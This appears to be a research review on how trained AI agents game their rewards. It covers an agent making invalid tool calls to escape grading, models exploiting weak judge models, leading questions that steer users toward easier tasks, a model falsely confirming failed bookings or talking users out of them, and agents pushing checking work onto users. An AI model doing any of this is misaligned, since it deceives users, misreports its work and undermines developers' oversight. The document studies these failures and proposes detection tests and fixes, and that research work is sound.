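In the same training loop, Composer also learned to avoid being graded by making invalid tool calls, such as badly formed instructions to read a file. Cursor originally discarded examples containing these calls, so Composer began making them on tasks it was likely to fail and was never penalized for those failures.

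Jackson and colleagues describe the broken calls as deliberate, but training could produce them even if the agent isn't planning them. On a hard task, most ordinary attempts fail, and training makes those attempts less probable. Because probabilities must add up to one, other actions become more probable, including broken calls that training does not evaluate. When questions score zero and the average score is negative, training also reinforces the questions directly.

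Cursor fixed the problem by including broken tool calls as negative examples. The fix is simple because nobody wants one. Treating questions as negative examples would teach the agent not to ask even when it should.

*rStar2-Agent* (2025) reports a close parallel. Its developers tried discarding attempts that exceeded the length limit, so that good reasoning wouldn't lose points for being long. Overlong attempts became more common, possibly because many were repetitive and nothing discouraged the repetition. The developers went back to giving them a negative reward.

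Broken calls can also spread when no attempts are discarded. In *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), which trains research agents, the software returned an error message after each broken call and let the attempt continue. After about 40 training steps, a small model often collapsed into producing large numbers of these calls. *SynPlanResearch-R1* fixed this by ending the attempt immediately after a broken call and treating it as a format violation. A rise in broken calls or questions is therefore not enough to show that the agent is escaping a penalty. Developers also need to check whether the behaviour is concentrated on tasks the agent would probably fail.

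### Judges that reward questions

Composer's questions avoided a loss. If a language model does the grading, a question can also earn points for how it reads. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters to predict what a person would say next in an everyday conversation, and superfluous clarifying questions appeared. A judge model of the same size compared each prediction with the person's real reply, giving up to one point for similar meaning and up to one for including all the information.

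The scores rose to about 1.4 out of 2, or 1.8 when the model reasoned before replying, but the model became worse at the task. The average log-probability it gave to the real replies, where higher is better, fell from −3.56 to −4.4 without reasoning and to −10.2 with it. Two people compared predictions with the real replies without knowing which were which. The untrained model's predictions won 36.5% of the comparisons, and those of the judge-trained models won none.

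Besides asking needless questions, the trained models wrote overlong replies, reaffirmed details of the conversation, repeated recent turns word for word and put several alternative replies in brackets. Gandhi and colleagues filtered out some of the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, but other tricks appeared. They don't report how often the models asked needless questions or how many points a question earned, so we don't know how much the questions inflated the scores. The models were also imitating people in conversation, not completing tasks for users.

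The tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge that Gandhi and colleagues didn't use for training because of its cost and usage limits. This is encouraging, but the models had learned to exploit the small judge, and training against the stronger one might have produced tricks that worked on it.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes a milder habit. The researchers asked GPT-4o to look for signs of reward hacking in their trained Llama models, and it identified stock closing questions such as "Would you like additional information?" The researchers didn't test whether these questions had raised the reward. The habit is milder because a user can ignore a closing question but is left waiting when a coding agent asks a question instead of editing.

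## Can an agent use questions to steer users toward easier tasks?

Whenever a user's answers help decide what counts as success, an agent can gain by steering the user toward a smaller job, because it then only has to succeed at that job. The theory is clear, and experiments show that a question's wording can change people's answers. But nobody appears to have shown a trained language-model agent talking users into an easier version of a task and then completing it. The closest case is a model that learned to talk users out of bookings it had failed to make.

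### Choosing which parent to ask

In most reinforcement learning, developers fix the reward function, the rule that scores each outcome, before training starts. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) considers an agent that learns its reward function from people while it is already acting. In the paper's example, a child can ask either the mother or the father which career to pursue, and the answer decides the career. The child gets a reward of 10 if told to become a banker and 1 if told to become a doctor, because becoming a banker is easier.

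Suppose the child knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child can then choose its own goal by choosing which parent to ask, and it does best by asking the mother. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can shift, on average, which reward function it learns.

Now suppose both parents would give the same answer, but the child doesn't know what it is. The child can learn the answer by asking either parent, but can't change it by choosing which one to ask. This way of learning is uninfluenceable, meaning that facts about the world determine the right reward function and the agent's actions affect only how much it learns about them.

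There is also a case in between. If the parents decide independently and each is equally likely to say either career, the child has an even chance of hearing "banker" whomever it asks. Its choice doesn't change the average, so the process is unriggable. But when the parents disagree, the choice still determines the career, so the process is influenceable. In symbols, a process is unriggable if

Σ P(h | π) e(h)

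is the same for every policy π, from any point in the interaction onward. Here h is a complete record of actions and answers, P(h | π) is its probability under the policy, and e(h) is the average of the reward functions that the record leaves possible, weighted by their probabilities.

An agent that can rig its goal may even accept a penalty to do so. Armstrong and colleagues add a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, whatever the career. The child who knows both answers still asks her, because it gets 10 − 1 = 9, compared with 1 for asking the father. Yet for either career taken alone, asking her lowers the reward, from 10 to 9 for a banker and from 1 to 0 for a doctor. They prove that for every riggable process, some relabelling of its reward functions makes the best policy accept a result that is worse by all of them. In this example, a penalty for the question would stop the child only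 if it were more than 9.

### Pointless questions and avoided ones

Armstrong and colleagues then trained simple agents on a grid of 12 squares. The agent starts one step away from some money, a stethoscope and the father, and two steps away from the mother. The money is worth 10 to a banker, the stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The standard agent takes its career from the first parent it visits. If it visits neither, it gives each career half weight.

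They compared it with a counterfactual agent, whose career is the one the mother would name if asked, whether or not the agent actually asks her. They treated the mother's answer as correct.

| What the parents would say | Standard agent's best policy | Its reward by its own count | Its reward by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Ask the mother, take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
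| Both "doctor" | Take the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Ask the father, do as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, either career equally likely | Ask the father, do as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent asks a pointless question. It can predict the mother's answer, but it only counts as a banker once it has heard her say so. It therefore takes five steps to reach the money instead of one. A conversational agent has a similar reason to ask when its score depends on the user's approval. It may be sure that the user will accept the smaller job, but it still needs the user to say yes.

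In the second case, the agent avoids a question because it knows the answer would reduce the reward it can get. If it asks either parent, it becomes a doctor and earns at most 0.7. If it doesn't ask, it still treats "banker" as half right, so it values the money at 5 and counts its total reward as 4.9. By the correct standard, it has taken the wrong object and lost 0.1.

Avoided questions are probably harder to notice, since an agent that doesn't ask looks efficient. In the earlier billing request, the user wants old invoices left alone but hasn't said so. If the score covers only what the user has stated, asking about the invoices can only add a requirement, so an agent that expects the answer to make its job harder scores better by not asking.

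In the third case, the agent visits the father because he is nearer, not to get an easier career, and it does the wrong thing when the parents disagree. Convenience alone can therefore lead an agent to a poor source. For example, it might rely on an old comment in the code when it could have asked the user.

### Steering that leaves the average unchanged

An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, an agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss decides its colour. If it plays white, it earns 1 when white wins. If it plays black, it earns 1 when white doesn't win. Before the toss, the agent can swap which reward goes with which colour. Each reward still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But after the swap, the agent earns 1 by not winning as white or by losing as black. Losing on purpose is much easier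 than winning, so the agent makes the swap.

An agent could steer users toward easier tasks across many conversations without changing the overall mix of requests. Suppose half of a coding agent's users want a full rewrite and half want a quick patch. The agent could steer users with messy code toward patches and users with tidy code toward rewrites. The mix could stay at half and half, so a developer who checked only whether requests were getting smaller would miss the steering. To detect it, the developer would have to compare what each user wanted with what that user ended up requesting.

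Armstrong and colleagues also prove that any unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average reward function, if the set of possible environments is large enough. This mathematical equivalence doesn't make the original process safe. For the two parents who decide independently, the counterpart includes a reward equal to one and a half times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward, which nobody would choose on purpose.

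### What the user would have said

The counterfactual agent on the grid illustrates a general remedy, which Armstrong and colleagues explain with a reward function written on paper in an envelope. If an agent is told to follow what someone will write there in an hour, it can write its own instructions. If it must instead follow what someone would have written had the agent never been switched on, it gains nothing by changing the paper.

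For an assistant, the equivalent would be to score its work against how the user would have answered a fixed, neutral question. Developers could ask a random sample of users that question before the agent says anything, then train a model to predict how other users would answer. The agent could still ask its own questions, but leading ones would no longer change the standard its work is scored against.

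This remedy depends on the default conversation. On the grid, the default policy was to go straight to the mother, which made her answer correct by definition. Someone must also choose a default for conversations with users, and a supposedly neutral question may favour one answer. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that designers must settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking. A learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

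*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes two more limits. An agent of this kind may ignore a genuine correction if the user wouldn't have made it in the default conversation. For instance, it might ignore a correction the user makes after learning, halfway through a job, that the chosen date library is no longer maintained. The agent also still has a reason to seek information, and the paper gives the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user, so the remedy removes the gain from leading questions without reducing needless ones.

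### Wording, menus, defaults and stopping

An agent makes a less stark version of the choice between two parents whenever it writes a question. Users often haven't decided every detail of what they want, so their answers can depend on which question the agent asks.

A question's wording can supply the answer. Armstrong and colleagues mention an algorithm that asks a user for a secret password and gains when the user enters it correctly, so it has an incentive to reveal the password while asking for it. The earlier question "Shall I just add a warning message?" is a milder case.

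*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence on wording. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's choices between alternatives. The researchers wanted those choices to fit the learning algorithm's assumptions, without changing what people valued. Participants first learned the scoring rules of a delivery game, then compared pairs of short routes. The control group saw the question "Which path do you prefer?" and the other groups saw different wordings. Each group had nine or ten people.

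Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" had a small but statistically significant effect, shifting choices toward the route that collected more points, as intended. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect on agreement with the standard it was meant to encourage. In a version of the game with random tunnels, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to draw attention to where the vehicle ended up as well as the points it collected. This significantly shifted choices toward a different standard, how closely the route followed the best decisions. These results show that wording can matter, but the sample was too small to estimate the size of the effect well. The results also suggest that an agent's wording could push users in a direction nobody planned.

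Information displayed beside the options had a clearer effect. In another experiment, with about 40 people per group, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed a calculated score for each route without telling participants to use it. Participants' choices shifted significantly toward agreement with whichever score they saw. An agent that labels one option "quick" and another "may break other code" might therefore influence a user more than one that only words its question carefully, even if both labels are true.

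Questions from a chatbot can also change what people believe. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), researchers asked witnesses misleading questions about a robbery, such as ones implying that the robbers came by car. A survey with such questions produced false memories in 21.6% of responses, a scripted chatbot in 26.8%, and a chatbot that generated its own replies in 36.4%. The generative chatbot also confirmed wrong answers. The researchers built it to mislead, so the result shows how effective leading questions can be in conversation, but it doesn't show whether an agent would learn to ask them.

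An agent can steer users by choosing which options to list. It can leave out the hardest option, or list three variants of the easy one so that it looks like the normal choice. It can also set a default, such as "I'll patch the function unless you object", and so count every user who doesn't read the message as having agreed.

The agent can also steer users by choosing when to stop asking. Suppose it repeats "Are you sure you need the full version?" until the user gives in, and treats the latest answer as final. If one in five of the remaining users gives in each time, 49% will have done so after three rounds. This works because the agent ignores the earlier refusals. In an unriggable process, the expected reward function after the next answer always equals the current one, which makes the process a martingale. In a conversation of limited length, no rule for when to stop can then change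 the average final reward function. An agent that kept every answer, and correctly allowed for people getting tired, would learn very little from a user giving in the third time it asked.

### Who decides whether the task succeeded

All these techniques help the agent only if the answer changes what it has to do to succeed. Suppose users want the billing code moved to a new date library, and the agent has a 40% chance of completing the move but a 95% chance of patching the one faulty function. Every user requests the move when asked an open question, but half agree to the patch if the agent asks, "Shall I just patch the function for now?"

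| Question | Success rate against the original request | Success rate against the request at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Leading | 0.20 | 0.675 |

The leading question halves the agent's success rate when success is measured against the original request, because a patch then counts as a failure. It raises the rate by more than two thirds when success is measured against the final request, so training on that standard would reinforce the leading question.

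Everitt and colleagues support the first half of this with an argument from causal diagrams. They show that if an agent tries to satisfy fixed preferences it can't observe directly, its only reason to influence what the user tells it is to learn more about those preferences. This assumes, among other things, that the agent's reward doesn't depend on the user's statements themselves. A developer who uses the user's final request or rating as the reward breaks that assumption. Many user simulators satisfy it by fixing the simulated user's goal before the conversation starts.

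*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when an AI system can change the preferences by which people judge it. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. The first showing counts as −100 but makes Bob a believer, so each later showing counts as +100. If each step is judged by Bob's view at the time, the system gains by converting him over three or more steps. If every step is judged by his final view, it gains even with a single step. Carroll and colleagues write that judging by the final view gives "carte blanche" for influence, and they consider ordinary RLHF similar, since people judge a reply after reading it.

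Judging by Bob's initial view protects him if he starts as a sceptic, but if he starts as a believer, the system does best by keeping him one, even if he later has doubts. A coding agent might similarly finish a migration that the user now realises was a bad idea. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences should count and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful in many settings. Scoring against the original request is therefore a good defence against steering, but it doesn't fully capture what users want.

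Questions can raise a user's rating even if they don't favour any answer. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or planning a trip. An assistant either answered at once or first asked two clarifying questions, each with two options and the pros and cons of each option. Every participant received one answer that met all stated requirements and two that each broke one of them.

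| | No questions first | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted unchanged, all answers | 46% | 60% |
| Accepted unchanged, correct answers | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted unchanged, answers breaking a requirement | 39% | 52% |
| Average time reading the answer | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |

The assistant deserved some of this increase, because its answers followed the preferences people had just expressed. But people also accepted more faulty answers and spent less time checking. They accepted 60% of faulty answers when the fault was in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when it was elsewhere. They identified the fault in 23% of cases, compared with 37% when it was elsewhere.

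Zheng and colleagues used prepared answers and didn't train an agent. But these figures suggest that an agent trained on users' acceptance could earn more reward by asking about the parts it was likely to get wrong, because the question would make the user less likely to object, whatever the reply.

### Advice that a request is too hard

An agent should sometimes recommend a smaller task. For example, the new date library a user wants might not support their version of the programming language, and saying so early saves time. If the score rewards only completion of the original request, the agent has no incentive to give this advice instead of attempting an impossible task.

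One solution is to fix the value of the alternatives in advance as well. Suppose the completed move is worth 1 to the user, a patch is worth 0.3 and a failure is worth 0, and the agent has time for only one attempt. A patch with a 95% chance of success has an expected value of 0.285, so the agent should recommend it only if the agent's chance of completing the move is below 28.5%. If that chance is 40%, the agent should attempt the move. The user's answers can reveal these values but can't change them, so the agent still gains nothing by asking leading questions.

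These numbers also provide a way to test whether an agent has learned to maximise success against the final request. Such an agent treats a completed patch and a completed move as equally good, so it will favour the patch whenever the move is less than 95% likely to succeed, however little the patch is worth to the user.

| Value of a patch to the user | Honest advice favours the patch when the move's chance is below | Steering favours the patch when the move's chance is below |
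|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 95% |
| 0.3 | 28.5% | 95% |
| 0.8 | 76% | 95% |

A tester could vary the agent's real chance of success, for example by adding or removing tools, and tell it how much each result is worth to the user. The tester would then check whether the chance of success at which the agent switches its recommendation changes with the user's values. An agent that underestimates its own ability will recommend the patch too early, but its switching point should still move when those values change. If the switching point stays near 95% regardless, the agent is probably steering the user.

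The test also needs to cover persuasion without a recommendation. The tester could give some users the agent's message and others a plain statement of the same facts. If half the first group choose the patch and a tenth of the second group do, the agent's presentation raised the share by 40 percentage points. An honest warning should produce about the same choices as the plain statement.

In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) used a similar paired design to study advice on questions with no correct answer. They put 220 such questions to six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. They first made each model pick a side, then asked for advice in new conversations, once as a user leaning toward that side and once as a user leaning toward the other. Two judge models scored each reply from −4 to +4, with positive scores for the side the model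 had picked. The average of the scores for the two replies measures how strongly the model favors its own position, and half the difference measures how far it follows the user. Scores of +3 and +1, for example, give 2 on the first measure and 1 on the second.

When Pradhan and colleagues asked six models to argue for a given side, all of them did so at nearly full strength, whether or not they had picked that side themselves. But when a user described a choice that someone might face and leaned toward one option, the models' own positions affected their replies. They gave one-sided criticism of the user's option in 46% of cases where the model had picked the other option, and in 16% where it had picked the same one. In 85% of the critical replies, the model didn't disclose that it had a view.

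Current models can therefore tilt advice without saying so, and a single conversation wouldn't reveal it. But these models tilted advice toward an opinion, and Pradhan and colleagues didn't test whether models also favour tasks they can complete more easily. Their method would test for that if it measured tilt toward the task the model is more likely to complete instead of the side it picked.

### The closest trained case

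In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, using conversation ratings from another copy of the model that played the user. In one setting, the user wanted to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool always returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the model admitted the error.

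The model learned three ways to avoid the poor rating. Most often, it falsely told the user that the booking had gone through. It also asked questions that cast doubt on the plan, such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" In other cases, it carried on as if nothing had happened, for instance by asking for more details.

Williams and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. They told it that the user couldn't see the tool's responses and that hiding an error was deception. The filter stopped the model from learning to lie about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of them instead. A question about the weather is harder for a judge to recognise as harmful than a false confirmation, because it looks like ordinary concern.

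Here the model steered the user with a leading question, a behavior that came from training on the user's verdict. This falls short of steering toward an easier task, because the model had already failed and didn't go on to complete a smaller one. The set-up may also have encouraged the behavior. The error message included an instruction not to suggest a booking after an error, which made discouraging the user a more natural reply than it would be in a real service.

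The same study gives a reason to check for steering separately for each user. In conversations resembling therapy, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in users who would reward it for doing so, even when those users made up only 2% of the total. It behaved normally with the others. In one variation, these susceptible users and the others began with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only as the conversation went on. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the rest. An agent might likewise learn which users accept a smaller task without complaint and steer only them, which would hardly change its average behaviour.

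No one has demonstrated an agent using questions to steer users toward easier tasks, but this is weak evidence that agents don't learn to do it. Most experiments with simulated users fix the user's goal, which gives the agent no reason to learn steering. Training on users' reactions does give it a reason, but while Cursor describes questions from Composer that put off edits, it doesn't report whether any of them reduced what the user asked for.

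## How can an agent pass its own work to the user unnoticed?

An agent can pass much of its work to the user without asking a question. It can deliver a fix it hasn't tested and let the user find out whether it works, or damage a file and leave the user to restore it. Developers who measure user burden by counting questions will miss this, and a reward based only on success doesn't discourage it.

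### Work that a question count misses

In the billing task, at least five kinds of work could move from the agent to the user.

| Kind of work | How it could reach the user | Questions counted |
|---|---|---|
| Looking things up | "Which version of the date library do you have installed?" | 1 |
| Running steps | "Run the invoice job on your machine and paste the output." | 0 |
| Checking results | "Fixed. Let me know if any due dates still look wrong." | 0 |
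| Repairing errors | The agent rewrites old invoices, and the user has to find and restore them. | 0 |
| Waiting and watching | The agent works for ten minutes and may stop at any moment for approval. | 0 |

The only question in the table might take the user a minute to answer, but checking the due dates could take an hour, because they would have to open invoices from several months.

The work of watching an agent is especially easy to overlook because it produces no messages. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), people working alongside a web-browsing agent spent only about 14 to 24 seconds intervening, but they had to monitor it continuously to be able to step in. A software practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said that following an agent's reasoning too closely made them less a user who benefits from AI and "more of a maintainer of AI".

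*HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separates three ways for a person to take part in an agent's task. Clarification supplies missing information, feedback corrects the agent's output, and control means approving, vetoing or taking over its actions. Counting an agent's questions mainly measures clarification. In tests across six kinds of task, treating the human as an equal partner recovered up to 65.4% of the tasks that agents failed alone. Giving the human a larger role brought smaller gains and sometimes losses. In an airline example, letting the human lead took 50% more turns than the equal partnership and reached the same result.

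Feedback from a person is therefore valuable, so an agent rewarded for success has a reason to seek it even when it could check its own work. Suppose the agent's first attempt at the billing fix has a 60% chance of being right. With a limited number of turns, the agent can either test the fix before delivering it, raising that chance to 90%, or deliver untested fixes and try again up to twice when the user reports a failure. If each new fix also has a 60% chance of being right, the second approach succeeds 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6% of the time. It therefore earns more reward when only success counts, although the user checks an average of 1.56 fixes instead of one and finds bugs that a test would have caught.

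### Agents that let the user check their answers

Agents learned something similar in a set of guessing games. In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) built eight practice environments, or gyms, with simulated users. An agent can talk to the user, search for information or submit an answer, for up to 16 turns. They set no penalty for taking a turn, but compared two ways of scoring a conversation. One added up its rewards, and the other gave less weight to later rewards. A model with 8 billion parameters averaged 0.508 across the gyms with the plain sum and 0.565 with the discount. GPT-4o, a much larger model that was already more than a year old, averaged 0.445.

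The discount gives the agent a reason to finish sooner, but every turn delays the reward equally, whether the user checks an answer or the agent looks something up.

Qian and colleagues also had people play the user in two of the gyms. In one, where the agent has to guess what the user is thinking of, their 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.610 with a simulated user and 0.780 with people. The simulator tended to reply "yes", "no" or "maybe", while people treated the task as a shared game and offered hints, such as roughly how long ago an event had happened. The agent did better partly because its users did more of the work, which the score did not measure.

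Yao, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization*, took UserRL as a baseline and tried to reduce its reliance on the user. They trained and tested small models on three of the games:

- In Function-Gym, the agent has to discover a hidden arithmetic rule with four inputs. It can see the result for any inputs except the test case, then submits a number for that case.
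- In Telepathy-Gym, it identifies something the user has in mind by asking yes-or-no questions.
- In Turtle-Gym, it explains the hidden twist behind a short, odd story. In one story, the "pile of excrement" is old code that nobody can maintain.

After a wrong answer, the agent can keep submitting new ones until it runs out of turns, and the user has to do some checking each time. Yao and colleagues examined a UserRL agent playing Function-Gym and found that it gathered information for only a few turns. After its first answer failed, it relied on the user's verdicts and kept guessing until it had no turns left.

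Qian and colleagues measure burden as the share of an agent's turns that are submissions. They don't count questions, which they class as interaction with the environment. This makes sense in Function-Gym, where a program calculates the results, but in the other two games they describe the same questions as direct communication with the simulated user. An agent that replaced five guesses with five yes-or-no questions would seem much less demanding on this measure, although the user would still have to reply five times.

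The measure is also a share of turns, so an agent can lower it by taking more turns. Three submissions give a share of 0.30 in 10 turns and 0.20 in 15, but the user checks three answers either way.

### What the penalties changed

Yao and colleagues first tried subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for each submission, and tested three penalty sizes. A larger penalty could reduce the number of submissions but also tended to reduce success, so tuning it didn't improve the trade-off. The researchers think the penalty discouraged exploration, and that such an infrequent reward gave the agent too little guidance on how to improve.

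BAO replaces this with two penalties and a set of examples. An agent loses 0.002 whenever it submits an answer immediately after another. It also loses reward if it fails with turns left over, which can happen when it thinks for so long that it uses up its text allowance. For instance, if it fails after 5 of 15 turns, it loses 0.02 on each of those five. It loses a further 0.5 if it can't finish even its first turn. Before this training, the model imitates conversations in which GPT-4o keeps track of its hypotheses, revises them when the evidence contradicts them, plans around the remaining turns and asks pointed questions.

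The table shows the results for models with 4 billion parameters. In the first two games, the score is the share of tasks the agent eventually solved. In Turtle-Gym, agents could also earn partial credit.

| Training | Function: score | Function: share of submissions | Telepathy: score | Telepathy: share of submissions | Turtle: score | Turtle: share of submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
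| UserRL | 0.526 | 0.38 | 0.659 | 0.43 | 0.059 | 0.76 |
| BAO | 0.692 | 0.21 | 0.659 | 0.19 | 0.113 | 0.29 |
| BAO without penalties | 0.718 | 0.38 | 0.561 | 0.53 | 0.081 | 0.87 |
| BAO without the special examples | 0.474 | 0.25 | 0.561 | 0.15 | 0.115 | 0.34 |

Without the penalties, the agent submitted answers in 87% of its turns in Turtle-Gym, compared with 29% for the full method. In Function-Gym, the shares were 38% and 21%. The agent without the penalties scored slightly higher in Function-Gym, so selecting for success alone would have favored the agent that made its user check more answers.

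But the difference was only two tasks out of 78. A smaller model showed the same pattern, with a difference of three tasks. In the other two games, the 4-billion-parameter version without penalties scored lower, even though it had the user check far more answers. Yao and colleagues also trained a Function-Gym agent with a smaller penalty of 0.0005 for consecutive submissions. It scored 0.731 with a share of 0.24, which matched the agent without penalties and relied much less on the user. GPT-5, with no special training, scored 0.744 with a share of 0.14. Most of the checking that agents passed to the user seems to have been unnecessary.

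The comparison without penalties removed both penalties, so we can't tell how much the penalty on consecutive submissions achieved alone. Raising that penalty tenfold, from 0.0005 to 0.005, lowered the share of submissions only from 0.24 to 0.21, while the score fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

The exact size of the penalty may have made so little difference because group-relative training, in its basic form, divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all eight attempts at a task fail and one of them loses reward for a repeated submission, that attempt gets the same weight whether it lost 0.002 or 0.2.

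The penalties alone didn't solve the problem. In Function-Gym and Telepathy-Gym, the agent trained without the special examples submitted less often than the UserRL agent but also scored lower. Yao and colleagues got the same tradeoff when they tuned a single weight. The burden on the user fell without a loss of success only when the model had also learned how to gather and use information. An agent that doesn't know how to check its own work can't start doing so just because it loses reward for leaving the checking to the user.

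An agent could also easily get around the rule against consecutive submissions by making a worthless query between guesses. It could then submit in half its turns without losing anything. The shares in the table suggest that the trained agents didn't make this their main strategy, but longer training might lead them to it. A stricter rule would require the turn between submissions to reveal something new.

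### Long answers and a weak judge

Submitting many answers can also help an agent exploit whoever checks them. In Turtle-Gym, a language model assesses how much of the hidden story an answer covers. Yao and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, a small model, as the judge during training and GPT-4o in the tests. They found that agents repeatedly wrote long answers that confused the small judge, which then leaked part of the hidden story or gave credit to answers that didn't meet its criteria.

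The UserRL agent wrote much longer answers than the BAO agent and scored higher in training. In the tests, it kept only 15.4% of its training reward, while the BAO agent kept 57.5%. If these percentages refer to the Turtle-Gym scores in the table, the UserRL agent scored about 0.39 in training and 0.06 in the test, and the BAO agent about 0.20 and 0.11. A developer who chose by training score alone would have picked the agent that was worse at the game and submitted answers more than twice as often.

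Some of the drop probably came from the change of judge, since a stricter judge would lower honest scores too. But the BAO agent's score fell much less under the same change. A real user would also have had to read each of those long answers.

### Measuring what the user does

The share of submissions is one of several measures of user burden, and each fails to count some way an agent can shift work to the user.

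| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions or turns | How often the agent interrupts | How much work each interruption demands |
| Words or tokens from the user and agent | Writing and reading | Work outside the conversation |
| Effort classes, as in UserVille | Questions that the user can't easily answer | Checking and waiting |
| Share of submissions | Repeated checking of answers | Questions, and the total amount of checking |
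| Waiting time | Delay | Whether the user could do something else |
| Change in the remaining work | How far the task moved on after a user's message | The time that the message took the user |

Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026), in *From Task Success to Productive Success*, measured the burden on users in tokens. Each token the user writes counts as one, and each token the agent writes counts as half, because people read faster than they type. They applied this measure to 184 finished sessions in which people worked with an agent on travel plans, tables of data or reviews of related research, and 42 in which people made a chart with GPT-5.1. Among travel plans with the top quality rating, the burden ranged from 854 to 60,324 weighted tokens, a factor of 70.6. An evaluation based only on success would treat the sessions with the lowest and highest burden as equally good.

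Longer conversations went with better work on some tasks and worse work on others. For reviews of related research, sessions that cost more tended to produce better work, with a rank correlation of 0.55. For charts, the correlation was −0.48, perhaps because people who ran into trouble both talked longer and produced worse charts. A token penalty that suited charts could therefore cut short useful discussion in research reviews.

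Users' ratings of a session don't reliably reveal the burden either. Among sessions of equal quality, people were somewhat less satisfied with those that took more effort. But their ratings of the outcome and of the communication showed no reliable relation to effort, and people who made charts were more confident in their work when the session had taken more effort. Training an agent on ratings like these may do little to discourage it from demanding effort from users, and might even reward it for demanding more.

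Imai and colleagues also compared the quarter of sessions with the best balance of quality and cost to the worst quarter. Users corrected misunderstandings an average of 0.22 times per session in the best quarter and 0.83 times in the worst. Agents asked about 1.8 probing questions per session in both, but the best sessions were roughly half as long, so these questions took up a larger share of the agent's turns. The researchers suggest that agents should clarify early so that users have less to repair later. That seems sensible, but part of the difference in corrections comes from how the sessions were ranked, because every correction adds tokens, which raises the cost and pushes the session toward the worst quarter.

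Token counts are a poor measure of work the user does outside the conversation. "Please check the invoices" and "They look fine" come to only a few tokens, even if the user spent an hour checking them. Token counts can also overstate the user's work, since pasting a long log takes one keystroke but counts as thousands of tokens of writing.

A token count misses the time a user spends waiting, because waiting produces no tokens on the user's side. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, studied the setting that controls how much a model reasons. On programming tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve at every setting, moving from the low setting to a much higher one raised the average charge from $0.27 to $1.24 and the average number of calls to the model from 14.7 to 28.4. A user would probably wait longer at the higher setting for a result that the low one also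 delivers, and the charge doesn't include that time.

This time is hard to value, because people can often do something else while they wait. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study with 16 participants, found that people spent 35% of their waiting time in other browser tabs. Several described this time as scattered and stressful, because they kept going back to see whether the agent had finished. The time lost to a wait is probably worth somewhere between nothing and the user's full hourly rate.

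Penalizing an agent only for the user's waiting time could lead it to pass more work to the user. If the agent runs a ten-minute test itself, the user waits ten minutes, but if it tells the user to run the test, its turn ends at once and the wait appears to be over.

Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *From Tasks to Turns*, instead measure how much work is left. They save the state of a task before a user's message and again after the agent has acted on that message. An agent then finishes the task from each saved state without further help. If T_A is the number of tokens it needs from the earlier state and T_B the number from the later one, the ratio T_B/T_A shows how the remaining work changed. A ratio of 0.5 means that the remaining work halved.

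In sessions based on real users' conversations, Wang and colleagues made 506 such comparisons, and in 409 of them the final quality was the same from both states. Measuring only success would have shown no difference in those 409, but the remaining work rose in some and fell in others. They give a breakdown for simulated code repair, where finishing from the later state took over 20% fewer tokens in 62.6% of the comparisons with equal quality and over 20% more in 19.6%. In one set of mathematics problems, the remaining work grew by over 20% in 55.0% of comparisons and shrank by over 20% in 11.4%.

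This could help a developer find the point in a long session where the user moved the work forward, but not whether the user should have had to. A short answer about old invoices might save the agent as many tokens as an hour of the user's debugging, and Wang and colleagues don't convert people's time into tokens. They also caution that their comparisons don't isolate the effect of the user's message, because the agent's own work between the two states changes how much work is left.

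To find work that an agent has passed to the user, a developer would need to compare the user's effort with the effort the agent saved. If the user takes 15 minutes to produce a test log that the agent could have produced with one command, the user has done far more work than the agent saved. By contrast, answering the question about old invoices takes a few seconds and may save an entire failed attempt.

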